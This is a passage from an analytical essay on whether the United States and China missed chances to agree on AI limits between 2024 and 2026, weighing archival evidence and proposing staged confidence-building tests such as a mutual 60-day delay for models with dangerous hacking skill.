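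The 2003 decision, though, could have been changed slightly by giving UN inspectors more time. They had been back in Iraq since November and were already destroying the illegal missiles. Their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March that the remaining tasks would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

### Which AI episodes could qualify

No American or Chinese decision about AI yet meets all four criteria. The table lists the episodes from 2024 to 2026 that come closest.

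| Episode | What makes it a candidate | What is missing | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | The two governments held their first talks on AI | A proposed limit | Chinese instructions on trading safety commitments for chips |
| Safety institutes' meeting in San Francisco, November 2024 | The United States could simply have invited China | A limit to discuss, as the meeting was about testing | Internal Chinese views on joining the network |
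| Chinese proposal for joint testing, reported in 2026 | It mentions "possible regulation" of dangerous capabilities | Terms, and a known American reply | Drafts, and the names of those who approved them |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Both leaders met while American companies were asking for a slowdown | An offer from either leader | Xi's briefing papers, and notes of what each side said about limits |
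| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Bessent planned to raise model testing | A known Chinese answer | The American proposal, and the instructions for replying to it |

The September summit is strongest on authority, because Trump and Xi could both have ordered their companies to comply. The joint testing proposal is the most specific, but it leaves out when a test result would oblige anyone to stop. The speeches in MIRI's collection can't fill these gaps because they are all public.

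Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that China, unlike the Soviet Union, has a strong motive to seek arms talks while it is still behind, because it is vulnerable to American action. This is an inference from China's position, and Ferguson thinks fear of American action could also lead China to move against Taiwan.

Three kinds of document could decide the matter:

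- **Internal directives.** An order telling Chinese laboratories to prepare for joint tests and possible delays would support the claim of a missed chance. A plan to move training to hidden sites after signing an agreement would refute it.
- **Computing plans.** A willing government might have planned for a ceiling on its largest training runs. Plans to expand without one prove less, because a prudent government would also prepare for the talks to fail.
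- **Negotiating instructions.** These are the most valuable, since they can include the concessions a government would have made if pressed. Public proposals show only its opening position.

An order's date matters as much as its contents. A Chinese order to speed up, issued in December 2026, might be a response to the American chip rule of November, while the same order from early 2024 would be much better evidence that Beijing never intended to hold back.

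Outsiders may wait a long time for such papers. In the 2000s, China's foreign ministry opened many of its files dating up to 1965, but it closed most of them again from about 2012. Defectors, memoirs and leaks may provide evidence sooner, but with the same problems as the stories about Stalin and Heisenberg. Chinese historians will need American records too, because Beijing may be just as wrong about whether Washington would have agreed.

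*Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) gives some reason to doubt that any one of these meetings could have changed the whole relationship. It divides American experts into four schools according to how aggressive and how capable they thought China was. It then estimates the probability each school would give to five possible futures, and how four changes to the past would alter those probabilities. No likely event became unlikely in any of the 80 new forecasts. For example, if Taiwan had prepared better to defend itself, the most worried school would have put the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years at 32% instead of 39%.

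Scoblic and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, based on interviews and published work, and called the exercise a pilot. The exercise concerns what American experts would believe, so it can't show what Beijing would have done. None of the four changes involved AI or a mutual limit. But a better meeting in Geneva would have left the disputes over Taiwan and trade and the wider rivalry unresolved, and any of them could have undone an AI agreement later.

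### Testing the rival now

Governments can test whether a rival would agree while the race is still under way. Larson recommends a series of small agreements in which each side can test the other's good faith without giving up much, or unilateral concessions as part of a consistent policy. For AI, the first agreement could be a 60-day delay, in both countries, for any new model whose hacking skill exceeds an agreed threshold. An American offer should specify the test, the deadline for a reply and what each side may inspect.

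With the earlier numbers, one matched trial raises the official's estimate that the rival is willing from 30% to 66%. After three matched trials, the estimate is about 98%, and the official should expect the rival to match the next trial 88% of the time. That would satisfy even the less frightened government in the worked example, which needed about 85% confidence before it paused.

A deceptive rival, however, would pass easy tests to win trust, just as it would make friendly speeches. So the stakes have to rise each round, perhaps starting with release dates and moving on to the size of training runs. Each round should require a cheater to give up something it wants to keep, while letting the honest side recover if the other breaks its word.

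A government that refuses an offer should record its reasons the same day. The record should include the exact terms, the estimated chance that the rival was sincere, the evidence that would change that estimate, and whether the government would have refused even a sincere offer. Adenauer's government could have answered that last question in 1952, and a clear answer would have spared historians much of the argument over whether misjudging Stalin would have mattered. Officials can keep the record secret for years, as long as someone who wasn't involved in the decision eventually checks it against what the rival did.

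Iraq's experience suggests that governments should also keep records of restraint. If a Chinese or American laboratory delays a dangerous model, its government should preserve the test results, the order to stop and logs of how the laboratory used its chips afterwards. Inspectors could then check a claim of restraint that the other side would otherwise have good reason to doubt.
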